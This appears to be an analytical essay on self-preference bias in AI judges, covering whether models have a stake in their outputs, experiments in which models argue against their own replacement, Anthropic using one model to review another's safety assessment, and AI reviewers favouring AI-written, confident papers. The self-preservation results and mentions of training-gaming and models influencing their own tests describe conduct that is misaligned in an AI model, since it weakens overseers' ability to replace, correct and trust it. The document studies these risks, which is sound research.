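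A false name does not refute this view. Suppose a man with amnesia is mistakenly told that he is a Mr Harris. He would probably resent hearing that Mr Harris is a fool, because he does care about himself, even though he is wrong about who he is. GPT-4o's preference for Gemini, after being told in the prompt that it was Gemini, could be the same kind of mistake. The reply also fits Feinberg's list, which includes unconscious drives, so its defenders can say that a thin drive is enough for a thin interest.

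The reply defeats the objection that a preference which follows a false name can't be self-regard, but it doesn't settle what that regard amounts to. If Mr Harris's bad reputation sticks, the patient may lose friends or work, and the insult may also hurt. Nobody has identified anything comparable that happens to GPT-4o when Gemini loses a word-association task. Desires also normally lead those who have them to act and give things up to satisfy them, as well as tilting their opinions. The word lists provide no evidence of such behaviour.

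It is also doubtful how specific the "me" is. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with how they behaved in nine kinds of test, such as whether they gave way to pushback. When a model saw the test questions, its predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with its behaviour. The correlation was 0.28 when it instead predicted the behaviour of "capable AI agents in general". Other models' predictions about themselves also matched the target model's behaviour at least as well as its own predictions did. The study concludes that a model's account of itself is mostly a theory of AI assistants, with a favourable bias added. That bias supports the idea of a thin self-regard, but the regard seems to be for a type of assistant and not a particular model.

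### Four cases that separate the possible causes

If a judge favours its own work out of self-regard, that favour should depend on some fact about the judge and the work. Four cases help to show which facts matter.

In the story-element study, judges overrated rivals' selections that were labelled as the judges' own, and who had really made a selection hardly affected their scores. This may be misplaced self-regard, like that of parents who dote on a baby the hospital has switched with theirs. A simpler explanation is that judges use labels of all kinds as shortcuts. Chae and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues in which judges attended more to the authorship label than to the content. However, Guey and Bougault got an inconclusive result in a pilot that presented the same draft to two models as "a draft you wrote" and as another AI model's draft. This was partly because the stated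 reason for about half of all rejections of edits was redundancy with other edits.

The judge named "Kingo" is harder to explain if self-preference reflects a lasting stake. In experiments by Lehr and colleagues, models given that name favoured Kingo and its supposed maker, Ramp AI. Kingo doesn't exist, so it can't gain anything, and OpenAI can only lose if GPT-4o praises an imaginary competitor. GPT-4o also paired words for "me" with "GPT" 98% of the time under its real name, but 6% of the time when the prompt told it that it was Gemini. The preference follows the name given in the prompt, so a different prompt can redirect it.

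Some judges also marked down their own text after Mahbub and Feng replaced some of its words with synonyms. The text still came from the same model and made the same claims, so in this case the favour follows the wording. People with a stake in an essay would normally still favour it after a light edit, provided they recognised it. Some judges may have marked their text down because they no longer recognised it, but that doesn't explain the change in judges whose recognition barely changed.

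Suppose two copies of a model run in separate conversations, and only one of them writes a text. Researchers then show the text to both copies in fresh conversations with identical prompts. Both copies compute the same probabilities, apart from tiny numerical differences, so the one that wrote the text favours it no more than the other does.

If the author instead judges its text in the same conversation where it wrote it, the record of the writing can make it more lenient, as Khullar and colleagues found. But the second copy, given that whole conversation, would be just as lenient about work it never did. This can happen in ordinary use, because a chat service may process successive turns of one conversation on different machines. Which copy wrote the text can affect the verdict only through the contents of the prompt.

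### Which thing would have the interest

Self-preference follows labels, names, wording and records of earlier turns, none of which could plausibly have interests. The most obvious lasting candidate for having interests is the set of weights, but the running conversation, the model family and the character the developer trained are also possible. One event can be good for some of these and bad for others. For example, if a company deletes a model's weights and releases a successor, the model family continues without those weights.

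The argument's last step also has a problem, because an interest need not last. An injured animal has an interest in relief even if it will die within the hour. Even if a judge had an interest during a conversation, showing that the interest continued afterwards would take more evidence. It is not enough that the judge regularly favours its own outputs across conversations, since this may show only that the same disposition is stored in the weights used for each one.

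A fair objection is that weights might store interests as dispositions, as a sleeping person's brain does. But what happens to a person one day affects them the next. Someone who gets an unfair review on Monday remembers it on Tuesday, and may have lost a job over it. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so Monday's verdict makes no difference to the model that answers on Tuesday. Thousands of copies may also be running at once under different names, each favouring a different name.

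An experiment in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) suggests that a developer could determine what a model treats as itself. Hao and Ho trained versions of five open models on 1,200 short dialogues each. In these dialogues, the model said what "I" referred to, such as its weights or its goal, and when that thing would cease to exist, but expressed no preferences or intentions. The researchers then asked each version to approve or reject proposals, such as deleting its weights or handing its work to another system. The table gives averages over the five models.

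| What the model learned to call "I" | Change in how often it rejects ending that thing | Says that an identical copy is itself | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its weights | +45 points | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | +27 points | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | +8 points | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | +24 points | 83% | 84% | 13% |
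| The running process | +52 points | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| Nothing (untrained) | – | under 1% | 47% | 58% |

Each version mainly protected what it had been trained to identify with. Models trained to identify with their weights usually refused to let anyone delete them, but accepted a shutdown if the same weights would keep running elsewhere. Models without this training rarely described an identical copy as themselves, and they accepted an unrelated replacement slightly more often than an identical one. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary models already have a settled stake in the survival of their weights.

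Training on a modest amount of plain description was enough to produce something that looks like self-protection, although Hao and Ho had removed every statement of preference from the training data. When configuring a successor, models trained to identify with their family, goal or preferences chose to make it their own continuation in 43% to 48% of cases, compared with 4% for untrained models. All these choices were answers to hypothetical questions, and each version came from a single training run, so the results don't show that the models would act this way with real systems. The study also didn't measure whether the trained models graded their own work more generously.

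### What would count as evidence of a stake

Kunda's caffeine example suggests how to look for a stake in a model. If a judge has something to gain or lose, its bias should grow when the verdict has consequences for it. The bias should also persist when it interferes with the judge's other goals, and it should benefit the same entity when the name, the wording and the conversation change.

The closest existing test of consequences, *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026), gave 23 models 1,000 software upgrade scenarios in which a new system slightly outperformed the current one. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the current system and once as its proposed replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model, given identical figures, argued against the upgrade as the current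 system and for it as the replacement. Thirteen of the 23 models had a rate above 40%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 3.5%.

A model that answered at random would have a rate of 25%, so the lower rates are hard to interpret on their own. But such a model would also argue against its assigned system in both roles 25% of the time, and Migliarini and colleagues found this extremely rare. The models with high rates therefore seem to side with their assigned system. As the current system, they tended to cite switching costs and operational risks that the scenario had not mentioned, and as the replacement, they tended to dismiss the same costs.

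The results fit role-playing better than a stake in the outcome. The same weights argued for both sides, so the bias could not have been protecting the weights. The side it favoured changed with the assigned role, as it did with the name Kingo. Instructions also mattered. A version of Qwen3, one of the most biased models, had its rate of bias fall from 77% to 48% when the prompt told it to put the company's utility above its "personal interests", and to 32% when the prompt told it to accept replacement. A role-playing model would respond to such instructions, although they did not remove the effect. Migliarini and colleagues say that their measure captures preferences revealed under constraint, not underlying motives.

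Other results in the study suggest that any such interest may belong to the model family. When the prompt described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the current system, the Qwen model's self-preservation rate fell by 9 points, and the rate for a version that reasons at length fell by 17. In a test with real models and their published benchmark results, Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed its own successor 89% of the time but the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27%. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly every challenger more than half the time, including some with weaker results. The researchers suggest that its low self-preservation rate may reflect excessive deference. If so, the test can't distinguish an impartial model from one that defers to any challenger.

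Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, varied what would happen to the model under evaluation, not to the judge. Three judges labelled 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe. Some prompts added a sentence saying that low scores would lead to the retraining or permanent shutdown of the model that wrote the answers. Others said that high scores would lead to its deployment to millions of users. Judges tended to become more lenient whichever consequence the prompt mentioned, although the prospect of deployment should have made a careful safety judge stricter. DeepSeek-R1 changed the most, flagging 33.1% of subtly harmful answers as unsafe with no added sentence and 23.3% when high scores would lead to deployment.

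The paper reports that 58 of 72 comparisons went in the lenient direction, but this count includes comparisons with no change. For example, judges almost never flagged refusals, so they had no room to become more lenient about them. The pattern still seems real, though weaker than the count suggests. Since the judges had nothing to gain from another model's survival, the results show that talk of consequences can itself change verdicts. A study that raised the stakes for the judge and found more leniency would need to control for this effect before attributing the leniency to the judge's stake.

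No published experiment seems to have varied how a judge's verdict on its own work would affect the judge. A suitable experiment would have each judge compare its own answers with equally good answers from other models under three conditions: the verdict has no consequences, it decides the future of the judge's own model, or it decides the future of an unrelated model. If the judge had a stake, its preference for its own answers should grow mainly when its own model was at risk. If it merely became more lenient whenever a prompt mentioned consequences, both threats should have a similar effect. If the bias came from familiar wording, neither threat should matter much. Repeating the test under a false name would then show whether the preference depended on the model's weights or its name.

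Evidence is also incomplete on whether models still favour themselves when they lose something by doing so. Migliarini and colleagues ran a version of their test in which the current system was a known security risk, and six models still favoured their assigned role at rates from 31% to 78%. But the risk fell on the company. A real test would require a model to give up something it reliably pursues elsewhere, such as a high score on a task it is trying to pass. Continuing to favour itself despite that loss would not be enough to show a preference, because errors can persist in the same way. People go on seeing two equal lines as unequal in a visual illusion even if they lose money on a bet about them. A preference normally weakens as people have to give up more for it, and it should strengthen as the reward grows.

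A model that passed all these tests would behave as if it had a stake. Whether anything would go better or worse for it, in Feinberg's sense, would still depend on what one thinks an aim or a desire requires.

### Whether a judge without a stake can be trusted

Even if a model has no lasting interest, its verdicts can be biased, although Lehr and colleagues note that people might expect neutrality from a machine without sentience. Bias depends on what the verdicts are, so a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too low is biased though it has no stake in the result. Most of the causes that could explain self-preference, such as familiar wording and shared mistakes, work without any stake.

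In some ways a bias without a motive is harder to deal with. A medical journal can remove an incentive by asking a reviewer with shares in a company to step aside, but when a judge simply favours familiar text, there is no incentive to remove. Hiding the authors' names also does little, as Ansari and colleagues found when they tested medical judges. Every copy of the model has the same bias, so asking a hundred copies for a verdict would reduce random error but not the bias.

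A judge without a stake would have no reason to hide its bias from testers. The upgrade scenarios suggest, however, that a bias measured in the laboratory may differ in use, even when it appears to come from an assigned role. When the prompt included the words "This is an evaluation", the self-preservation rate of the Qwen model that reasons at length fell from 33% to 20%, while the rate of the version without that reasoning hardly changed.

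## What happens when AI reviews AI research

Bias in a reviewer matters most when its verdict is hard to check. This is often true of research, because other researchers may need years to establish whether a paper's conclusions hold up. Language models now write research papers and help review them, so a model can end up reviewing a paper it wrote.

### How much reviewing AI already does

AI conferences receive more papers than their reviewers can comfortably handle, and several now use language models to help with reviewing. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised trial at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that offered optional AI feedback on 20,000 reviews. About 27% of the reviewers then changed their reviews. *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) lists ICLR 2025, AAAI 2026 and ICML 2026 as conferences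 that use language models in reviewing or let reviewers use them.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) notes that reviewers also use AI tools without permission, often against the rules. Zhu and colleagues cite one estimate that models had substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text at recent AI conferences, and another that at least 15.8% of ICLR reviews had AI assistance. The assisted reviews scored papers about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same papers, which raised the probability of acceptance by 3.1%. These estimates date from 2025 or earlier, so the current share is probably higher.

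When a model writes the whole review, its marks can be higher or lower than people's. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 conference papers. It was too generous to papers that people had rated poorly and closer to the human marks on strong ones. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), Gemini was generally more favourable than human reviewers. The OpenAI and Claude models came closer to the human marks for rejected papers and ordinary accepted ones, but were harsher on papers the conference had chosen for talks. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), phrases such as "highly recommend" and "suitable for publication" appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by people.

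Some automated research systems have a built-in reviewer. The AI Scientist (Chris Lu and colleagues, 2024) proposes ideas, runs experiments, writes a paper and then scores it in a simulated review. According to *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), such systems have already produced papers good enough for an ICLR workshop and for ACL, a major conference on language processing.

### A model reviews its developer's safety assessment

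Anthropic has used one of its models to review its own safety work. In April 2026 it released Claude Opus 4.7 with a system card that assessed the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. Before publication, Anthropic gave a near-final draft of that chapter to Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it had decided not to release to the public. Mythos Preview could also read internal discussions on Slack. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), a commentary on the card, reports that Anthropic told Mythos Preview to compare the draft with those discussions and look for material misrepresentations or missing concerns.

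Mythos Preview called the draft a fair summary and then listed its weaknesses. Some of the opening points were "milder" than the detailed sections or than the language researchers had used during the work. The authors had written under time pressure and wanted longer to explain one set of results about how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic also had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier models. Mythos Preview advised readers to bear these limits in mind. Anthropic printed the review verbatim and, according to the technology site allthings.how, broadly agreed with it.

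In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, Anthropic describes such reviews as an experimental source of extra assurance that the assessment is accurate and complete. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, argues that when a company can't publish the information behind a claim, or has reasons to prefer one answer to a messy question, outsiders may find it easier to believe that it reported a model's answer honestly than to trust its own judgement. This argument depends on outsiders trusting the model's judgement, but Anthropic both trained the model and wrote its instructions.

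The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, objected that the question was too narrow. Mythos Preview checked whether the chapter matched what Anthropic's staff believed, not whether those beliefs were right. If the staff had all overlooked a problem, even a perfect review of this kind could have missed it. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, suggested giving the model versions of the summary that were unreasonable to different degrees and seeing whether its verdict changed. Without such a test, a favourable review is hard to interpret, because a reviewer that approves everything would also have approved this draft.

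Mythos Preview also reviewed the Opus 4.8 assessment and called it broadly accurate and candid. It recommended qualifying the conclusion that the model's habit of speculating about its graders did not affect its outward behaviour, because no evaluation had tested specifically for training-gaming, in which a model behaves well in order to score well in training. Anthropic had to add a precaution to this second review because, without it, Mythos Preview found on Slack its earlier review of the Opus 4.7 chapter and produced a very similar one.

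These reviews aren't a clear case of self-preference, because Mythos Preview was judging a report about a different Claude model. A more relevant risk is that it was lenient towards its own model family or its developer. Anthropic's test of lenient grading found almost no favouritism towards Claude in Mythos Preview, but that test used transcripts of an agent at work, not safety reports. Both reviews contain criticisms, which is evidence against simple leniency. However, a reviewer that compares a draft with internal discussions will mostly find concerns that staff have already raised.

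Critics have also objected to how much of its testing Anthropic leaves to Claude. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post about an earlier system card, Mowshowitz wrote that most of the card consisted of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. Under time pressure, Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it, and the company warned that a misaligned model could influence its own tests this way. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, credited Anthropic with publishing this but wanted independent evaluators with real authority. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that when evaluators come largely from one model family, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions, though it adds that this doesn't show Opus 4.8 to be unsafe.

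### AI reviewers and AI-written papers

*LLM-REVal* simulates peer review of papers written by people and by language models. Li and colleagues took 100 real ICLR submissions on ten topics and had DeepSeek models write a paper from each one's keywords. DeepSeek-R1 then played three reviewers, the authors replying to them, and the senior reviewer who sums up. The simulated conference accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6 out of 10.

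| Papers written by | Average score | Wins against the matching paper | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.94 | 26% | 49% |
| DeepSeek models | 6.21 | 66% | 78% |

The average scores differ by less than 0.3 points, yet the acceptance rates differ by 29 percentage points. Many papers must have scored close to 6, where a small shift decides whether a paper is accepted.

Running experiments would have taken too long, so Li and colleagues had the system predict the results in the AI-written papers. The reviewer accepted 78% of these papers, though it could hardly have detected this serious defect. Human reviewers who see only the text can also miss invented results, but in this simulation the scores depended little on whether the research had been done.

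Li and colleagues then asked people to compare the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewer had favored the AI-written paper over the human one by the widest margin. The annotators preferred the human paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI-written one in 33.3%. Those percentages fit 30 judgements split 17 to 10 with three ties, and chance alone would often produce a split that uneven. The pairs are also unusual, because choosing the widest margins tends to select the reviewer's largest mistakes. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the human papers were better, but stronger evidence that the AI reviewer was overrating AI-written papers, because people should have agreed with it most readily where it saw the largest gap.

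Wording seems to explain part of the gap. When a model reworded 40% of the text in human papers while keeping the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, an increase almost as large as the gap between the two groups. Li and colleagues also found that AI-written papers used a more varied vocabulary, with about 43% distinct words against 26%. That comparison is less informative because the AI-written papers were shorter, and shorter texts repeat fewer words.

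Another of their findings could matter for AI safety research. Human-written papers whose abstracts used more negative keywords got lower scores, and the low-scoring papers disproportionately dealt with subjects such as bias, risk, adversarial attacks and limitations. Real ICLR reviewers had given some of these papers middling marks, and ICLR had accepted one. AI-written papers scored higher the more of these keywords they used, perhaps because they framed the same subjects positively. This is a correlation in a small sample, but much alignment research reports risks and failures, so a reviewer with this leaning would mark down typical papers in the field.

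The simulation shows a preference for AI-written papers in general, not just for those written by the reviewer's own model family. DeepSeek models wrote the papers and DeepSeek-R1 reviewed them, but the same patterns appeared when Li and colleagues repeated the reviews with GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5.

### The same findings in more cautious words

Comparing different papers can't fully separate style from content, so Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compared versions of the same papers in *Style over Substance?*. They had Claude Opus 5 write a more confident and a more cautious version of each of 504 submissions to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted, and told it to keep the evidence, the scope of the claims and the structure. Six models then reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10. The researchers counted 4.5 as the threshold for acceptance. The table gives the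 share of papers with each outcome.

| Reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Only the confident version passed | Only the cautious version passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
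| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |

All six reviewers favoured the confident version. Gemma and Qwen hardly ever changed a decision because they gave nearly every paper a high mark. Gemini often changed its decision in both directions, which fits its unsteady scoring. Its marks for the same paper had a standard deviation of 1.24 points across runs, compared with about 0.5 for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6.

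The reviewers seem to have penalized caution more than they rewarded confidence. The original papers contained 1.5 hedges, such as "may" or "appears to", per thousand words. The confident versions contained 0.8 and the cautious ones 13.6, so the cautious versions were much further from normal writing. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident ones significantly above them. When the researchers added hedges to the confident versions, scores fell with all three models they tested.

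Hedging changes a paper's content as well as its style, because a claim that something "may" be true is weaker than a claim that it is true. An automatic check of factual consistency gave the cautious versions the lowest score of the four kinds of rewrite (0.895 out of 1), and the score rose to 0.935 once the researchers removed the hedges and intensifiers. Some of the penalty for hedging may therefore be a reasonable response to weaker claims. But both versions reported the same experiments, and it is hard to justify Sonnet 4.6 accepting a fifth of the papers only in their confident form.

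Sonnet 4.6 was also the reviewer that agreed best with people. Its agreement with human reviewers on the original papers was 0.882, higher than the 0.835 between the human reviewers. A reviewer can evidently agree well with people on average and still have this bias. People may reward confident writing too, in which case agreement with them would hide the problem.

Claude Opus 5 wrote both rewritten versions, so any preference for Claude's wording would have largely cancelled out between them. Comparing the rewrites with the originals is a better test, because a judge that favoured text reworded by another Claude model should have preferred the confident versions to the originals. Sonnet 4.6 showed no significant preference, but this is weak evidence against such a bias because the rewriting left 57% to 80% of the sentences unchanged.

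### One's own model or any model

Having a model judge its own work against a person's can't show whether it favours its own work in particular. A model that prefers its own paper to a better one by a person shows unearned self-preference, but it might have preferred any AI-written paper, including another model's.

Data from real conferences doesn't easily settle the question either. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) points out that earlier studies had measured AI use in papers and in reviews without examining how the two interact. Any such comparison has to account for paper quality. Suppose that AI-assisted reviewers are too generous to weak papers, as Zhu and colleagues found GPT-5-mini to be, and that weak papers are more likely to be AI-written. AI-assisted reviewers would then appear to favor AI-written papers even if they had no preference for AI text.

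*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) includes a test that does separate model families, although it concerns reviews and not papers. The researchers inserted errors into real papers in astrophysics and machine learning and had AI systems review them. Three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then voted on whether each review had caught the error. For each reviewing system, the researchers compared the judge from its own family with the other two:

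Δ = (share of errors that the same-family judge counts as caught) − (average share for the other two judges)

A positive Δ could come from favouritism or from a judge that is generous to every system, so the researchers also looked at split votes. If family made no difference, the same-family judge would be outvoted in about a third of them. It was outvoted in 25.2% of 107 splits for astrophysics and 23.2% of 108 for machine learning. The paper concludes that judges did not favour reviewers from their own family by enough to inflate the results. This is reassuring only for the narrow task of checking whether a review found a known error, because a judge assessing a paper's importance has no known answer to check against.

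In the closest result on research itself, Chae and colleagues' judges gave a proposal a slightly higher mark when it was labelled as the judge's own work. Conferences that hide authors' names would remove this bias, since it is a preference for the label. Where names are visible, reputation matters too. Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues tested nine models, and all of them favoured authors from prestigious universities when the papers were otherwise identical.

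No published study seems to have had several models write full papers and then review one another's without being told who wrote them. In Ansari and colleagues' study, models judging medical answers ranked their own answers, and those of related models, higher than other judges did, so AI reviewers of papers may well do the same. But the evidence on research so far mostly shows that AI reviewers prefer AI-written text and confident wording, which would help every AI author.

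Tests of self-preference on alignment research are also missing. A useful test would be to plant flaws in alignment papers written by several models and by people, then measure whether each model misses more flaws in its own papers than in the others. The planted flaws would provide the ground truth that alignment research normally lacks.

### What a small bonus does at the cut-off

Even a small self-preference can have a visible effect when a reviewer accepts only the highest-scoring papers. Suppose 1,000 papers are equally good and the reviewer's own model wrote half of them. No reviewer is perfectly consistent, so the scores still vary, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and papers by the reviewer's own model get a bonus of 0.2. If the conference accepts the 200 papers with the highest scores, on average about 114 of them will be by the reviewer's own model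 and 86 by others.

The cut-off score, t, has to let in 20% of all the papers. If Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below t, then:

½ × [1 − Φ(t − 0.2)] + ½ × [1 − Φ(t)] = 0.20

The solution is t ≈ 0.95. The reviewer accepts 114 papers (22.8%) by its own model and 86 (17.2%) by the others, while a fair reviewer would accept about 100 of each. The bonus is too small to notice in any single review, but it makes a paper by the reviewer's own model about a third more likely to be accepted.

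The effect grows as selection gets stricter. If the conference accepts only the top 5%, the reviewer accepts 30 papers by its own model and 20 by others, so its own model's advantage rises from a third to a half. At the top 1%, which might decide prizes, the advantage is about 70%. This happens because a small shift in scores proportionally changes the number of papers above the cut-off more when the cut-off is further above the average.

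Human peer review is also unreliable. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS, another large conference, in which a second committee would have rejected about 57% of the papers that the first accepted. Random error of that size matters more to a single author than a bonus of 0.2. But random errors affect everyone and tend to even out over many papers, and an author can resubmit and hope for better luck. If one model reviews for several conferences, its bias affects a resubmitted paper in the same direction each time.

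The bonus also accumulates when a project must pass several rounds of selection. Suppose the same reviewer chooses the top 20% of ideas, then the top 20% of proposals based on them, and then the top 20% of the resulting papers, with fresh random error each time. The share produced by its own model rises from 50% to 57%, then to 64%, and then to about 70%.

### Choosing among drafts and training on the scores

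An automated research system can write many drafts and submit the one it rates highest. A fixed bonus for its own writing doesn't affect that choice, since every draft gets it. But a reviewer also prefers some of an author's drafts to others, such as those with fewer hedges, so submitting the highest-rated draft selects for whatever the reviewer likes.

In the example, suppose the reviewer's own model now writes four drafts of each paper and submits the one it scores highest, while other authors submit a single draft. Suppose also that the model gives the chosen draft the same score again when it reviews it. All the papers are still equally good, but the reviewer now accepts 167 papers by its own model and 33 by others. Most of the gap comes from the extra drafts, because without the bonus the figures would be 156 and 44. Any author who could consult the reviewer before submitting would gain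 in the same way, but a system that reviews its own drafts always has that access.

The example overstates the effect, because a real reviewer's scores change between runs and some drafts really are better. Suppose instead that a draft's score is the sum of its true quality and how well it suits the reviewer's taste, and that the two are unrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best-rated of four drafts then scores 1.46 points above a typical draft, of which 0.73 is real improvement and 0.73 is overrating. A second reviewer with unrelated tastes would on average credit only the real improvement. If the same model reviews the paper, it repeats the overrating and nothing reveals the error. Xu and colleagues saw such a pattern in Llama 2, which overrated its chosen translations more when it had more to choose from.

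In *LLM-REVal*, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 revise the rejected papers according to the reviewer's comments and resubmit them. By the third round the reviewer had accepted every AI-written paper, but 5% of the human-written ones were still failing after five revisions. Some of the improvement was real, since human annotators found that revising the AI-written papers had improved 81 of the 174 problems that rewriting could fix (47%). Resubmission also helps by itself, because the rejected papers averaged 5.79 before revision and a small random increase in score could bring them to 6.

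Training a model on a reviewer's scores goes further than using them to choose among drafts, because it changes what the model writes. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for high-scoring outputs, and the model gradually produces more outputs like them, so its next drafts start with more of the features that the reviewer likes. Many training methods also penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. In a simple version of the example, where the score equals quality plus taste, training with this penalty raises each part in proportion to its variance. If drafts vary little in quality but a great deal in style, most of the gain in score will come from style.

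Sonnet 4.6 scored papers lower when they contained more hedges, so a model trained on its verdicts might learn to drop caveats even when the evidence was no stronger. In a safety assessment, those caveats may be what a reader most needs. If the new model then became the reviewer, it might mark cautious papers down further, partly because its own confident style would be more familiar to it.

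## What would make an AI reviewer independent

An AI reviewer is independent if its errors and leanings do not follow the author's. It has to avoid favouritism and also catch mistakes the author missed. Even if it treats every author alike, its approval is little evidence that the work is correct when it overlooks the same mistakes as the author.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes four ways to separate a reviewing model from the model that wrote the original. The reviewer can start without the conversation that produced the work, without memory of earlier reviews, and without a subordinate role that invites deference. Anthropic needed the precaution about memory when Mythos Preview found its earlier review on Slack. The reviewer can also have different weights, though Song points out that even a different model may make the same errors.

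### How errors get past a fair reviewer

Suppose an author model misses 30% of the serious errors in its drafts, and a reviewer also misses 30% of serious errors. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the author's, it misses 30% of the errors that the author left in, and 0.30 × 0.30 = 9% get through. If it instead misses 80% of the errors that the author left in, 0.30 × 0.80 = 24% get through:

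share that gets through = (share the author misses) × (share of those that the reviewer also misses)

Neither case involves favouritism, because the reviewer would give the same verdict whoever had written the work. The reviewer's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem either. Suppose the author misses 30% of errors, and the reviewer also misses 30% overall but 80% of those the author missed. The reviewer would then miss only about 9% of the errors the author caught, so it would score the same on a general test as an unrelated reviewer that missed 30%. But 24% of all errors would get past both author and reviewer. With an unrelated reviewer that missed 60% of errors, and so did much worse on the test, only 18% would get past both.

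In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each write solutions to 116 programming problems. A reviewer then read each draft without running it and submitted a final version. Hidden tests determined which programs were correct.

| Author | Wrong drafts | Reviewer | Wrong drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
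| GPT-5.5 | 33 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 left 36% of its own wrong drafts unfixed, while Opus left 21% of the same drafts unfixed. But each model left 70% of Opus's wrong drafts unfixed, so a reviewer from another company was no better at fixing them. Those ten drafts are too few for a precise figure, and a reviewer may fix a program by solving the problem from scratch without noticing the original mistake.

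GPT-5.5's reviews also made Opus's work worse overall, because they broke 13 correct programs. The cheapest good option was Opus working alone, which solved 106 problems at about $0.23 each. GPT-5.5 with Opus as reviewer solved 104 at about $0.44 each.

### Matching remedies to causes

Each common remedy for self-preference addresses some causes and leaves others in place.

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | What it leaves | Cost |
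|---|---|---|---|
| Remove labels and names | Labels and reputation | Style, taste and shared mistakes | Almost nothing |
| Review in a fresh conversation | Commitment to an earlier turn | Style, taste and shared mistakes | Loss of useful context |
| Reword the work first | Recognition and familiar wording | Agreement with the content | An extra step that may change the meaning |
| Score against a checklist | Vague standards | Wrong verdicts on single items | Someone has to write the checklist |
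| Correct the scores | A known average bonus | Every error in the work | Repeated measurement of the judge |
| Use a judge from another family | Favouritism towards the judge's own family | Tastes and mistakes common to most models | A second supplier, and perhaps a weaker reviewer |
| Use a panel | One judge's peculiarities | Mistakes that most of the panel makes | Several times as many calls |

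Removing labels works when the label causes the bias, as it did for the story-element judges that Chae and colleagues tested. But the medical judges that Ansari and colleagues studied were about as biased with the names hidden as with the names shown.

A fresh conversation addresses a model's commitment to what it has already written, which also affects leading models. In Tsui's test, Claude Sonnet 4 was 41% less likely to correct a mistake in its own turn than the same mistake in a user's message. A fresh conversation may still improve reviews only slightly, since Song's reviewers did not do significantly better in one. Mahbub and Feng tested rewording. Changing two words reduced unearned self-preference, but the bias returned when the judge paraphrased the rival's whole answer.

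The reviewer has the same weights after any of these three changes, so it will probably still miss many of the errors that the author missed.

### Checklists, forced choices and corrected scores

A checklist breaks one overall verdict into yes-or-no items, which should leave less room for taste. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested this on items that a program could verify. For each of 12 judges, the researchers measured how often the judge passed items that an answer had failed. They divided the judge's rate on its own answers by its rate on answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism.

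On programming problems, where each hidden test was one item, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for GPT-OSS 120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but close to 1 for several others. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, getting 97% of its verdicts right. Its ratio is probably so high partly because it made few mistakes about other models' programs. A strong model's failures are also harder to spot, but this doesn't explain the whole effect. When the researchers grouped programs by how hard the judges found them, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups.

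Open-ended items leave more room for bias. On a medical benchmark with items such as tone of communication, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. Judges also favoured themselves more on items that describe a fault than on items that describe a strength. Dropping the items on which judges disagreed reduced the bias, but more reasoning effort did not. In a research review, however, the items judges disagree on may be the most important ones, such as whether a result matters.

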